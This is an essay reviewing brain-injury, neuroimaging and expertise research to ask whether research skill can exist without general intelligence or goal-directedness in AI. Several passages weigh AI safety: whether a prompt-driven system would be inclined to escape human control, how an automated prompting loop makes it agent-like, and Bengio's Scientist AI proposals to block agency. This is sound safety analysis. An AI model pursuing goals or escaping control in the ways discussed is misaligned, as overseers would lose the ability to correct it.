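Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 equally educated humanities specialists who had taken no mathematics courses since school. Everyone listened to short statements and had four seconds to think about each before judging it true, false or meaningless. Some statements were mathematical, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant." The others concerned nature or history, such as the claim that a citizen of ancient Greece who could not pay his debts became a slave.

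The mathematicians correctly judged 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the general-knowledge statements, so the two kinds were about equally hard for them. The humanities specialists scored 64% on general knowledge but only 37% on mathematics, where guessing would give 33%.

When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose on both sides of the brain in the intraparietal sulcus (a groove towards the top and back of the head), the lower temporal lobes and parts of the prefrontal cortex. This happened for algebra, analysis, topology and geometry, with a little extra activity for geometry. Thinking about general knowledge raised activity elsewhere, including the angular gyrus and the front of the temporal lobes. The two sets of regions overlapped only in small areas of the frontal lobes, which Amalric and Dehaene think may help with reflection and decisions of any kind.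 A looser statistical threshold enlarged the overlap but did not extend it to the language areas, which were active mainly while people listened to the statements.

The mathematical regions did coincide with those that both groups used for simple subtraction and for recognising numerals. The match remained when Amalric and Dehaene left out every statement that alluded to numbers. They suggest that advanced mathematics grows out of much older abilities to judge number and space. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari points out that the scans can't show which came first. Learning arithmetic may lay the foundation for higher mathematics, or becoming a mathematician may change how a person does arithmetic. He suggests teaching advanced mathematics to people who don't know any and tracking what changes.

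These results support part of Yudkowsky's picture, because mathematicians seem to reuse something old. But the results do not test his example, because none of the statements required anyone to shape a tool or work out someone else's plans. The small overlap with general knowledge therefore does not show that mathematics is separate from those skills.

Amalric and Dehaene also showed people pictures. The mathematicians responded less than the humanities specialists to faces in one region on the right side of the brain, and more to tools in one region on the left. These differences may or may not be connected with the Fields medallist who struggled to read eyes, or with handaxes. Amalric and Dehaene advise caution, since nobody knows whether the differences affect behaviour or whether mathematical training causes them.

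The groups also differed in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain involved in motivation and attention. Part of it became active in mathematicians only when they heard mathematics, and in the humanities specialists only when they heard nonmathematical statements. This fits the ordinary observation that specialists care about their subjects, but it does not show whether they could do the work without caring.

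### Algebra and logic apart from language

Mathematics may borrow from language, since both build larger structures out of smaller ones, as in 2 × (5 − 3) and "The man saw the boy who kicked the ball." The linguist Noam Chomsky has suggested that mathematical ability is an abstraction from language. If so, a machine might also need something like grammar to do mathematics.

Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2012), in *Thought Beyond Language*, compared reasoning about language with reasoning about algebra. They gave 21 volunteers pairs of statements and asked whether the two meant the same. A language pair might be "Z was paid X by Y" and "It was X that Y paid Z", and an algebra pair "X minus Y is greater than Z" and "Z plus Y is smaller than X". In a separate task, the volunteers judged only whether the same statements were grammatical. Both tasks required reading, so comparing them largely removes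 the effect of reading and leaves the reasoning.

Comparing meanings in the language pairs raised activity in the usual language areas on the left side of the brain. Comparing the algebra pairs did not, even though the volunteers read the algebra as English sentences. It raised activity on both sides around the intraparietal sulcus, much as in the mathematicians. Algebra was slightly harder (78% correct, against 84% for language), so a lack of effort can't explain why it didn't raise activity in the language areas.

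Other researchers disputed the result, and Monti (2012) replied that they had misread the method. Friedrich and Friederici (2009), in *Mathematical Logic in the Human Brain*, had already found something similar, with formulas in symbolic logic involving Broca's area, a well-known language region, only very selectively. By contrast, *Algebra dissociates from arithmetic in the brain semantic network* reports that algebra depends more than arithmetic does on regions that handle meaning, including the angular gyrus. The findings may be compatible, because algebra could rely on these regions more than arithmetic does and still much less than ordinary sentences do.

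Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009), in *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, had compared language with logical inference in the same way, and also found that some areas responded more to logic and others more to language. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, thought the language task was a weak point because judging who did what to whom also takes general mental effort, so the areas that responded to it may not all be language areas.

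Kean and colleagues located each person's language areas by comparing brain activity while the person read sentences and while they read strings of nonsense words. They then gave the participants three kinds of reasoning problem. In the first, participants saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and had to guess the rule. The second kind was puzzles with geometric patterns, and the third was arguments containing statements such as "If the block is large, then it is not yellow." Guessing the rules raised activity in the language areas slightly, by less than a quarter as much as reading sentences did. Making the patterns or arguments harder had no detectable effect there.

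### Patients who lost grammar

A brain region can be active during a task without being needed for it, and patients who have lost the region can show whether it is needed. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Strokes or an infection had destroyed much of the left side of the brain around the language areas. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced competence in mathematics.

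None of the men could reliably match a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" to the right picture when the alternative showed the lion killing the man. They could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, although subtraction also depends on order. They also rarely made the mistake of ignoring brackets, for example by working through 36 ÷ (3 × 2) from left to right and getting 24 instead of 6.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
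|---|---|---|---|
| Written sentences with reversible roles (guessing gives 50) | 42 of 100 | 43 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| Subtraction in either order | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Addition | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Division | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Calculations with brackets | 45 of 64 | 52 of 64 | 43 of 64 |

Two of the men also had trouble with number words, and all three calculated in digits. Varley and colleagues concluded that an adult can calculate without the grammar and vocabulary of language. They left open whether the brain has separate rules for mathematics or uses a mechanism shared with language, which a person can still use for numbers after losing the ability to use it for words.

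The tests covered school arithmetic, and Varley and colleagues did not ask S.O. for a proof. His case does not show that a mathematician can still do research after losing language. Nor does it directly test Yudkowsky's claim, which concerned other people and tools, because grammar is only one part of how we deal with people. Kean and colleagues note that some patients with aphasia can still infer causes and other people's beliefs. If a patient keeps those abilities along with mathematics, the case can't show whether mathematics depends on those abilities.

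Some patients do lose both language and calculation. The review *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes 14 people with a progressive disease that impairs language. Calculation was the worst affected of their number skills, and as a group they did worse with numbers than 28 healthy people even after the researchers adjusted for language scores. But a disease or stroke can damage neighbouring brain tissue and harm both abilities even if neither depends on the other, so a patient who loses only one is usually more informative.

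*Differentiating core and co-opted mechanisms in calculation* (2013) raises the alternative possibility that the skill survived because the brain rearranged itself after the injury. In that case, healthy people might normally use language areas for calculation, and the patients would have found another way to do it.

The patients whose general reasoning was measured had also kept that ability. Kean and colleagues gave their rule-guessing task to two men with profound aphasia, S.A. and G.S. S.A. has the same initials and illness as the man Varley tested two decades before, and appears to be the same person. He solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40, and neither differed reliably from healthy people of similar age. On the pattern test, which measures fluid intelligence, they scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their age, better than about 99% and 96% of people.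 These cases are good evidence that people can reason without grammar, but they don't show whether people can do mathematics without general intelligence, because both men had plenty of it.

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson brought much of this work together in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (*Nature*, 2024). They argue that some people who lose language can still reason, and that others speak fluently but reason poorly. They also point to features that make languages efficient for passing on information. In their view, language transformed human culture by letting people hand on what they had learned, but it does not produce complex thought.

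The argument by Varley and colleagues is strongest for adults. They allow that grammar might help children learn other systems with similar structure, and children learn most of their mathematics from people who explain it in words. Research also requires reading papers and persuading colleagues, so a mathematician who lost language might still have ideas but would find it very hard to do her job.

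### The multiple-demand network

The best evidence on Yudkowsky's side comes from a group of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become more active during many kinds of hard tasks. The neuroscientist John Duncan called them the multiple-demand system. They respond when people hold locations in mind, do arithmetic or read computer code, and in 2013 Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher reported that the same small patches of cortex respond to very different tasks. Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and others compared patients with injuries in different places and found that damage to the network lowers fluid intelligence. But some patients with frontal injuries still score highly on intelligence tests.

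The brain regions that Amalric and Dehaene found for advanced mathematics largely coincide with this network. If mathematicians use the same regions as people solving puzzles or reading code, their skill may depend on a general ability. Most of an AI alignment researcher's work, including programming and designing experiments, might then depend on that ability too.

Amalric and Dehaene doubt that the network is fully general. The easiest mathematical statements activated it more than the hardest questions on nature and history, so it doesn't respond to difficulty alone. Kean and colleagues found that guessing rules and solving pattern puzzles engaged the network, but harder logical arguments did not and instead raised activity in other frontal and parietal areas. They add that social reasoning and everyday reasoning about physical objects each use systems outside the network.

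This last point counts against a strong form of Yudkowsky's claim. If mathematicians used the same machinery to prove theorems as to guess what a rival wants, we would expect both tasks to use the same brain regions, and they mostly don't. But a long deception takes planning as well as quick guesses, and planning seems more like the work of the multiple-demand network.

The general-knowledge questions are also a limited comparison, because judging a statement about ancient Greece mostly involves searching memory and weighing the results. Amalric and Dehaene accept that the network they found supports various kinds of flexible, abstract and novel reasoning and contributes little to reasoning from stored knowledge. That description is close to the definition of fluid intelligence. Their results therefore suggest that advanced mathematics depends on both a fairly general ability to handle new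 problems and specialized mathematical knowledge. If so, people who want a narrow researcher would probably most like to leave out the general ability.

### What a scan can and cannot show

The same brain region can be active in two tasks for different reasons. Amalric and Dehaene's scanner measured cubes of brain 1.5 millimetres across, each containing roughly a hundred thousand nerve cells, and separate groups of cells within one cube could do quite different things.

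It is also risky to infer what a person is doing from which region is active. Suppose that a region is active in 90% of tasks that involve reasoning about space and in 60% of tasks that do not. Someone who gave a new task a 50% chance of involving space, and then saw the region respond, should raise that figure only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6,

or 60%. The multiple-demand network is a poor clue for just this reason, because so many tasks engage it.

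Even if two skills use the same brain tissue, a person can have one without the other. The brain region that controls the hands is active in both typing and playing the piano, but many typists can't play the piano. Shared regions therefore do not show that an AI developer who wanted one skill would have to build the other.

Two skills can use separate brain regions even if learning one depends on the other. Adults who can read have a region in the left side of the brain that responds especially to written words and is separate from the areas that handle the meaning of sentences. Yet nearly everybody who reads learned to speak or sign first, and it would be very hard to teach reading to someone with no language. Similarly, a mathematician might need language, or practice at dealing with people, only while learning, and a scan of an expert would not show this.

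Kean and colleagues ask whether the separation of language from logic follows from the demands of the tasks or is an accident of evolution. They suggest looking for similar separations inside neural networks. If networks trained in quite different ways kept developing the same separations, the tasks themselves would probably be the cause.

### Machines that do mathematics

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, resembles the shallow prover that Yudkowsky imagined three years earlier. It wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it improved by attempting a vast number of problems and learning from the proofs that passed. With the help of a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, and matched the score of a silver medallist.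 People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the system took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

General-purpose language models overtook it within a year. At the 2025 Olympiad, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit.

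Since then these models have solved much harder problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch released the set in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version. The following month OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Outsiders can't use the model, so they can't test how good it is at anything else.

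Yudkowsky expected broad systems to come first, and in mathematics they have taken the lead. One explanation is that proving hard theorems depends on abilities that also serve other purposes. Another is that companies have spent far more on general models, which they can sell to almost anyone. Developers also train these models intensively on mathematical problems with checkable answers, much as DeepMind trained AlphaProof, so their skill at theorems could come mostly from that practice rather than from knowing history or being able to write a persuasive letter.

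Training a large model on mathematics alone, with as much computing power as a general model receives, would help tell these explanations apart. If that model fell far short of the general one, the general model's other training probably matters.

The record so far shows how developers reached this level of skill, but not that they had to do it this way. Adult mathematicians seem to make little use of their language areas when they think about mathematics, while today's leading models began by learning to predict text. This difference makes it less likely that advanced mathematics requires either route. However, both people and these models can do much besides mathematics. Even AlphaProof, the closest to an exception, started from a pre-trained language model, and DeepMind used a version of its general-purpose model Gemini to turn about a million ordinary problems into practice material.

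## Patients who kept their intelligence but lost planning or drive

Some brain injuries leave a person's language, memory and test scores almost intact but damage the ability to plan, or the drive to start anything. People with these injuries are the closest human evidence on whether research skill can exist without goal-directedness, since a few of them were experts before they were hurt. Some still have wishes but cannot organise their lives around them, while others seem to have hardly any wishes left.

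### EVR

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR. He was a successful accountant until he was 35, when surgeons removed a tumour from his brain. The operation also destroyed the underside of both frontal lobes, above the eye sockets, and the lower part of the surfaces where the two lobes face each other. The rest of his brain looked normal on several kinds of scan.

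He then put his savings into a business with a man his family distrusted, and went bankrupt. Employers dismissed him from one job after another because he came late and could not organise his work. Two marriages also ended. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, because he compared each one's menu, seating and management. His behaviour did not improve over eight years.

None of this appeared in his test results. His IQ was in the range psychologists call superior, which starts at about 120 and includes fewer than one person in ten. He also passed the Wisconsin card sorting test, which often reveals frontal damage. The person taking it sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which to use, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. Because EVR did so well on tests, some people who dealt with him thought he was malingering.

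Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later gave EVR written problems about awkward social situations. He thought of sensible ways to handle them and predicted the consequences about as well as healthy people did, then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

EVR still had goals, such as making money and eating out, but he seems to have lost the ability to settle on one option and drop the rest. Damasio argues that feelings normally mark some options as bad before we have reasoned about them, so a person without these feelings keeps deliberating. Other researchers dispute this. If he is right, it matters for research, because a scientist can always think of far more experiments than she has time for and has to reject most of them quickly.

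Eslinger and Damasio found no such change in patients whose frontal lobes were injured on the outer side or higher up on the inner surface. EVR's case shows that a person can do well on tests and still run his own affairs badly. But nobody asked him to do research, and accountancy has clearer rules than research.

### An architect who could not get started

Puzzles and exams usually consist of well-structured problems, in which the starting point, the goal and the permitted steps are fixed in advance. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. An ill-structured problem leaves some of these open. The solver has to decide what the problem is, answers can be better or worse but no single one is right, and no rule determines when to stop. Designing a house is ill-structured because the client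 may not know what she wants until she has seen sketches.

Early-stage research is ill-structured for the same reasons. A chemist who gets a strange reading does not know whether she has made a mistake or a discovery, which of its features need explaining, or what an explanation would look like. Once she has two hypotheses and a test that separates them, most of the remaining work is well-structured. The agents that Chen and colleagues built began at this later stage, because people had already picked the faults and decided how to score a repair.

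In 2000 Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman described PF, an architect with damage to the right prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe. They asked him to redesign their laboratory space and gave the same task to a healthy architect of similar age and education. PF understood the task and said it was very simple.

Architects usually begin by working out the client's needs and the important constraints. They then try out rough ideas in a preliminary design, refine one of them and draw the details. PF still had a sophisticated knowledge of architecture and handled the first phase well, but he could not get from describing the problem to solving it. He began the preliminary design only two thirds of the way through the session and produced three separate fragments that he did not develop. The abstract ideas from his first phase did not affect his drawings, and he never reached the details.

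In Goel's theory of design, a designer can either make one idea more detailed or move sideways to a different idea while both are still vague. Preliminary design depends mostly on sideways moves, and Goel and Grafman thought the right prefrontal cortex was important for these moves. For the chemist, a sideways move would be to stop asking which impurity caused the reading and ask whether the instrument was measuring something else.

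One patient and one healthy architect are a small sample, and two healthy architects might also work very differently. Larger groups show a related pattern. Goel, Gossai and colleagues (2023) report in *Right BA 10 lesions impair performance on real-world planning* that damage to the foremost part of the right frontal lobe harmed planning on realistic tasks but not on puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi. In York University's *The Differential Roles of the Prefrontal Cortex in Real-World Problem Solving*, Goel's group attributes the difference to laboratory tasks being well-structured, while real-world problems have both well-structured and ill-structured parts.

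PF, like EVR, had a goal, which was to give the client what he wanted. His case shows that a professional can keep a specialist's knowledge and use it skilfully to analyse a problem, yet be unable to produce anything new with it. That would be a serious defect in a narrow AI researcher, but a machine need not fail where PF did. Today's language models can produce twenty rough alternatives to a design in a minute, though they may be worse than an architect at seeing which one deserves more work.

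### Patients who start almost nothing themselves

Patients with auto-activation deficit, also known as athymhormia or psychic akinesia, come closer to having no goals. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) defines the condition as a loss of spontaneous mental activity that outside stimulation can completely reverse. Patients typically report that their minds are empty when nobody is prompting them. The damage is usually on both sides of the basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain that help to start movements and, it seems, thoughts. Causes include carbon monoxide poisoning, small strokes, a lack of oxygen and, in one case, a wasp sting.

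The neurologist Michel Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes a 60-year-old university professor, widely respected in his field, who had been so energetic that he started work at three in the morning. After several tiny strokes he lost interest in nearly everything. He said he had to force himself to get up and ate only on principle. Habib followed him for more than seven years, during which he never began a conversation. He would sit motionless until the examiner asked the first question, then answer briefly and very appropriately. When Habib asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always said he had been thinking of nothing at all.

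The professor showed no sign of depression, boredom or anxiety. His memory was intact and his general intellectual level high. His only significant failure was on the Wisconsin test, which EVR had passed. He had not found the first rule after 50 attempts. He still did some of his teaching, but only as a routine, and he attended board meetings without ever speaking first.

Other patients are even more passive. Habib describes a retired police officer who did not ask for food even after more than 24 hours without eating, and who ate dishes he used to dislike as readily as his favourites. A 19-year-old woman in Corsica, who had survived carbon monoxide poisoning, sat down on a bench in the village square one morning to rest before going home. Her parents found her in the same place after sunset. Another time she got badly sunburnt on a beach because she stayed where she was when her umbrella's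 shadow moved off her.

Several groups of patients had normal scores on tests of reasoning. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients with normal intellectual capacities who became active when someone stimulated them. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later reported eight patients with inertia and loss of drive whose intellectual function was preserved. Some of these patients also had compulsions, such as a need to count until they reached a multiple of nine, so even people who start almost nothing may repeat a pointless action. Brain scans of seven of the eight showed the prefrontal cortex using less energy than other parts of the brain, although the injuries were mostly far below it.

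The reward system seems to be involved. *Disconnecting force from money* (2008) compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit and 13 unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease, which also often causes apathy. The two groups did equally well when an experimenter told them how hard to squeeze a handgrip. They then squeezed for money and could win more by squeezing harder. Both groups sweated more when the stakes rose, but the patients with auto-activation deficit did not squeeze harder. They apparently registered what the money was worth, but this did not make them try harder. This fits Ngo's claim that human drive comes from evolved rewards, and the patients' normal scores fit his claim that much of our intellect would survive without those rewards.

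### Whether drive and reasoning recover together

Two patients who recovered in opposite ways provide better evidence that drive and reasoning are separate. The first was a 58-year-old travelling salesman, whose case Habib quotes from other neurologists. He had two small strokes in the thalamus, which relays signals between the basal ganglia and the frontal lobes. At first he was inert and had trouble with memory and abstract reasoning. The cognitive problems disappeared over the next 12 months, but he remained inert. Each morning he stayed in bed until someone encouraged him to get dressed, then went back to bed or sat in an armchair all day.

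The second patient, LD, was a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart stopped after a heroin overdose. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes three years of testing him. Between the second and third year, his drive and emotional responses improved by about 75% on a rating scale. He chose films to watch, went shopping and began to dream again. His ability to plan barely improved, and he still depended on other people for anything complicated.

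| Test | Healthy average | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (visual patterns) | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal IQ | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Rules found in a card sorting test | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Words beginning with a given letter | 16 | 3 | 9 |
| Sorting rules named correctly | 14 | 2 | 3 |

LD's case is imperfect evidence because his brain damage was spread over many areas, a movement disorder may have hidden some of his drive, and nobody had tested him before the overdose. Riveros and colleagues found that the upper part of his basal ganglia was the most damaged and the lower part had largely survived. They suggest that the upper circuits serve cognition and the lower ones motivation. Together, the cases of LD and the salesman make it unlikely that drive and reasoning are a single ability that injury weakens as a whole.

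### Reasoning on request

A question-answering AI would resemble the professor in some ways, doing nothing until somebody asked it a question and then answering well. The patients seem to show that this is possible, because they could reason while wanting very little at the time. On this reading, the machine could do the thinking for a human scientist who supplied the curiosity. It would also be hard for such a machine to cause trouble by itself because, just as the professor had little inclination to interrupt a meeting, it would have little inclination to escape human control.

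The same cases support a more pessimistic reading, in which the patients lost exactly what open-ended work requires. Habib mentions the professor's teaching and meetings, but no research in those seven years. A prompt can only elicit work that someone else has already turned into a question, and forming the question is often the hard part of research. Prompting also had no lasting effect on the salesman, who stopped whatever he was doing as soon as the encouragement ended. Habib notes that some patients don't behave appropriately even when prompted.

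The professor's failure on the card test is also hard to explain by a lack of drive alone. The examiner presents each card and asks for a response, so the patient never has to start anything. He has to guess a rule, try it, and change his mind when the answer is wrong, which is closer to experimental science than most tests in a neurologist's clinic. The professor may have lost some ability to form and test hypotheses along with his drive. Or forming a hypothesis may require a spontaneous thought, even when someone else prompts it. Shugar, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) suggest something like this for disorders of the basal ganglia, comparing the difficulty of starting a thought to the way some Parkinson's patients freeze when they try to walk.

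The objection that prompts wear off matters less for a machine. Nobody can ask a professor all day what he will do next, but a short program can ask an AI every few seconds and feed each answer back to it. This would overcome much of the inertia but also remove much of the safety, since a system that keeps working out the next step and then takes it is acting like an agent, whether or not it wants anything. To preserve the safety, developers would have to leave the prompting to people, which would limit how much the machine could speed up their work.

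### The loss of fluid intelligence

In 1995, John Duncan, Paul Burgess and Hazel Emslie raised a different objection: they doubted that patients with frontal damage and high IQs had kept their intelligence. The usual IQ tests, such as Wechsler's, partly measure vocabulary and general knowledge, which a person can retain after an injury. Duncan and his colleagues gave such patients a test of fluid intelligence, in which they had to work out patterns in unfamiliar shapes. The patients scored more than 20 points lower on it than on the Wechsler test, a gap that healthy people with similar Wechsler scores did not show.

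If this objection applies to PF, he was an architect who had kept his knowledge but lost much of his ability to handle new problems. His failure would then be weak evidence about planning or goals as such, and would suggest that open-ended work requires general intelligence. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to build an AI researcher without it. The objection also weakens the optimistic reading of auto-activation deficit. Patients may answer an examiner's questions well because the questions call for things they already know, and a research assistant that could only do that would be able to supply existing knowledge but not solve new problems.

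Lost fluid intelligence probably does not explain everything. Someone who scores 128 on the Wechsler test and 106 on the test of fluid intelligence does better than about 97% of people on the first and still better than about 65% on the second. People with average fluid intelligence hold down jobs and manage to choose restaurants, so a drop of this size cannot account for what happened to EVR. It could more easily explain why an outstanding scientist stopped having original ideas. EVR's injury also lay mostly outside the multiple-demand network, and it is damage to that network that lowers fluid intelligence.

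LD's results support the same conclusion. His fluid intelligence, measured by Raven's matrices, was close to average, but he did very poorly at card sorting and could not plan anything complicated. He left school after eight years, so his scores don't suggest that his fluid intelligence had once been much higher. Goel and colleagues also report that their patients' planning problems did not depend on whether the task was new to them. If the patients had simply lost the ability to solve new problems, novelty should have mattered.

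The professor is harder to classify. His case could support either explanation, because Habib reports a high level of intellectual functioning but no score for fluid intelligence, and the card test the professor failed depends on fluid intelligence as well as on frontal circuits. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to test fluid intelligence in a group of former researchers with auto-activation deficit, prompt them through an unsolved problem in their own field, and compare them with healthy colleagues with the same scores. Such patients are rare, and nobody seems to have tried this.

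### Expertise from before the injury

All three experts acquired their skill while they were healthy. EVR trained as an accountant, PF as an architect and the professor in his science, and each had decades of ordinary ambition before the damage. As with Drexler's amnesic scientist, we cannot tell from their cases whether someone who already had the deficit could become an expert. The professor used to start work at three in the morning, which presumably helped him learn as much as he did.

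Cases of early brain injury suggest that acquiring knowledge may require more than keeping it. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and others described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Like EVR, they had normal basic cognitive abilities and chaotic lives, but unlike him they also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems on paper. EVR had learned social rules before his operation and could still recite them, whereas these two seem never to have learned them properly. Two cases are not many, and social rules are a special kind of knowledge because people learn them largely from how rewards and punishments feel.

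This gap in the evidence may matter less for a machine. A person needs drive to become an expert because nobody else can make her study for ten years. A neural network's developers choose the data it trains on, and the training procedure adjusts it after every example, so it may not need drive in the human sense to learn from existing knowledge. But scientists also learn by choosing what to study next, and developers who reward a system for discoveries so that it learns to choose well may also be training it to pursue goals.

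### A scientist with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, has proposed a design that avoids this kind of training. He described an early version in a blog post, *AI Scientists*, and based it on an idealised scientist who reads everything and forms theories that explain it, but never performs an experiment. He compared this scientist to a theorist in pure physics. The system has no goal and does not plan. It may still have theories about why people and other agents behave as they do, just as a biologist can understand predators without hunting.

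The design has two parts. One part proposes theories and estimates how probable each of them is, given the data, with simpler theories getting more weight. The other part answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(*answer* | *question*, *data*) = Σ P(*answer* | *question*, *theory*) × P(*theory* | *data*),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose the chemist with the spoiling compound thinks that heat is the cause with probability 70% and light with probability 30%. If heat is the cause, a sample in a warm, dark place will spoil with probability 90%. If light is the cause, it will spoil there with probability 10%. The system's answer to whether the sample will spoil is then

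0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

In practice no computer can list every theory, so Bengio would train large neural networks to approximate the calculation.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) developed the idea under the name Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that a system can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without human-like agency, because it can use predictions like the one above to design experiments. A standard method is to choose the experiment whose result is expected to reduce uncertainty the most. If the sample spoils, the probability of heat rises from 70% to about 95%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to about 21%. A sample left in a warm place in sunlight would spoil with about the same probability under either theory, so the chemist would learn almost nothing from the result. A program can rank the two experiments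 without caring why the compound spoils.

Scientist AI would have a broad world model, and Bengio and colleagues hope it could speed up work in fields as different as medicine and AI safety, so it is not narrow in knowledge or capacity. They treat narrow expertise as a separate way of reducing risk. Their proposal tests only the claim that research skill can exist without goal-directedness. Patients with auto-activation deficit are the nearest human parallel for that claim, but a limited one, because they kept the remains of a lifetime of goals and Scientist AI would never have had any.

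Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to keep agency from developing, such as fixing the training objective in advance so that the system cannot improve its score by influencing the world. The question-answering part has the same weakness as the system Ngo imagined, which writes plans but has no drive to carry them out. In the blog post, Bengio called this part the "AI Agent" because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then carry out the answer. He considered the part that only produces theories the safest, but it would be much less useful to a scientist who could only read its theories and not ask it questions.

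The design leaves people to run the experiments, decide how much risk is acceptable when the system estimates that an action could do harm, and decide what is worth asking. The chemist's calculation began after she had noticed that the compound was spoiling, decided that it mattered, and reduced the possible causes to two. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to propose the causes itself, which would cover part of what PF could not do. The chemist would still have to decide that the spoiled compound deserves a month of work, and give up on it when something better appears.

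## Scientists working outside their own field

A scientist who changes fields keeps her intelligence, ambitions and work habits, but lacks the knowledge that people in the new field spent years acquiring. This is roughly the opposite of a brain injury that takes away a person's drive or general ability but leaves specialised knowledge in place. How well she does in the new field shows how much of her competence was specific to the old one.

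If most research skill carries over between fields, an AI that learned to do one science well would already have much of what it needs for the others. If little carries over, a developer could more reasonably hope to build an AI that is excellent at research in one field and a beginner at everything else.

### Psychologists who don't study memory

Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, gave the same research problem to three groups. Four participants were psychology professors who studied memory. Six were professors of social or developmental psychology who had done little or no work on memory. The other 30 were Carnegie Mellon University undergraduates who had never taken a course in psychological research methods. The two groups of professors had published similar numbers of journal articles, averaging 41 and 36, but the memory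 researchers averaged about 20 publications on memory and the others 1.5.

The problem concerned the spacing effect, the finding that people remember things better when they leave longer gaps between study sessions. The participants read two simplified theories about its cause. In one, we associate a memory with the surroundings and mood in which we study, and spaced sessions cover a wider range of these, which makes a match with the test conditions more likely. In the other, the mind uses the gap between encounters to estimate how long it will need the information, and forgets more slowly when the gaps are long. Memory researchers had not settled which theory was right, so nobody could recall the answer.

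Participants then had up to 40 minutes to design experiments on a computer. They could vary six things, including the number of study sessions, the gap between them, the delay before the test and the type of test. Before each experiment they predicted the results. The computer calculated the results from a mathematical model of memory and added a little random noise. Participants could use these results to design another experiment.

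Schunn and Anderson had sorted the skills in advance. They wrote each one as an if-then rule, such as holding a variable constant if it has nothing to do with the theories. They counted a skill as general if its rule required no facts about memory. This gave ten general skills and three specific to memory research.

The outside psychologists did as well as the memory researchers on the general skills. All ten professors mentioned the theories while designing their first experiment, whereas 64% of the undergraduates with higher mathematics SAT scores and 6% of the rest ever mentioned a theory while designing an experiment. The undergraduates often chose badly spaced values for their variables, which the professors never did. The professors were also better at noticing when the effect of one variable depended on another, and they rarely mistook noise for a result. More than a third of the undergraduates,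 but none of the professors, defended a conclusion about at least one theory purely from their own opinions or experience, even though they had just run experiments on it.

On the three specific skills, the outside psychologists did no better than the undergraduates. The memory researchers were more likely to vary the type of test, because they knew that memory effects often depend on it. In the simulation, spacing made no difference when people completed words from their first few letters, a test that does not require deliberate remembering. The memory researchers also always chose study gaps and test delays of similar length, which matters under one of the theories, while the outsiders often did not.

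This missing knowledge affected the outcome. All four memory researchers correctly concluded that the theory about surroundings was wrong in the simulation, but far fewer people in the other groups did. The memory researchers also needed fewer experiments, 2.8 on average against 4.8 for the outside psychologists, because they could handle more complicated designs. The outside psychologists used sound methods and simple designs but often did not reach the right conclusion in the time available.

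### How general the general skills are

With groups this small, the absence of a difference between the professors proves little for any single skill. If 39% of outside psychologists would defend a theory from opinion alone, the same rate as among the stronger undergraduates, the probability that all six would avoid doing so is

0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. One result like this could be luck. The evidence is better than that because the same pattern appeared on most of the general skills.

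Schunn and Anderson concluded that scientists acquire these skills through experience and that general reasoning ability isn't enough to explain them. They compared undergraduates above and below the group's median on the mathematics SAT, who averaged 728 and 586, and found only a small overall difference in the general skills. But both groups had got into a selective university, and the professors had been through many more years of selection. People who naturally think like experimenters may also be more likely to become scientists. The comparison suggests that ability measured at 18 doesn't explain the whole difference between professors and undergraduates, but it can't show how much of the rest comes from training.

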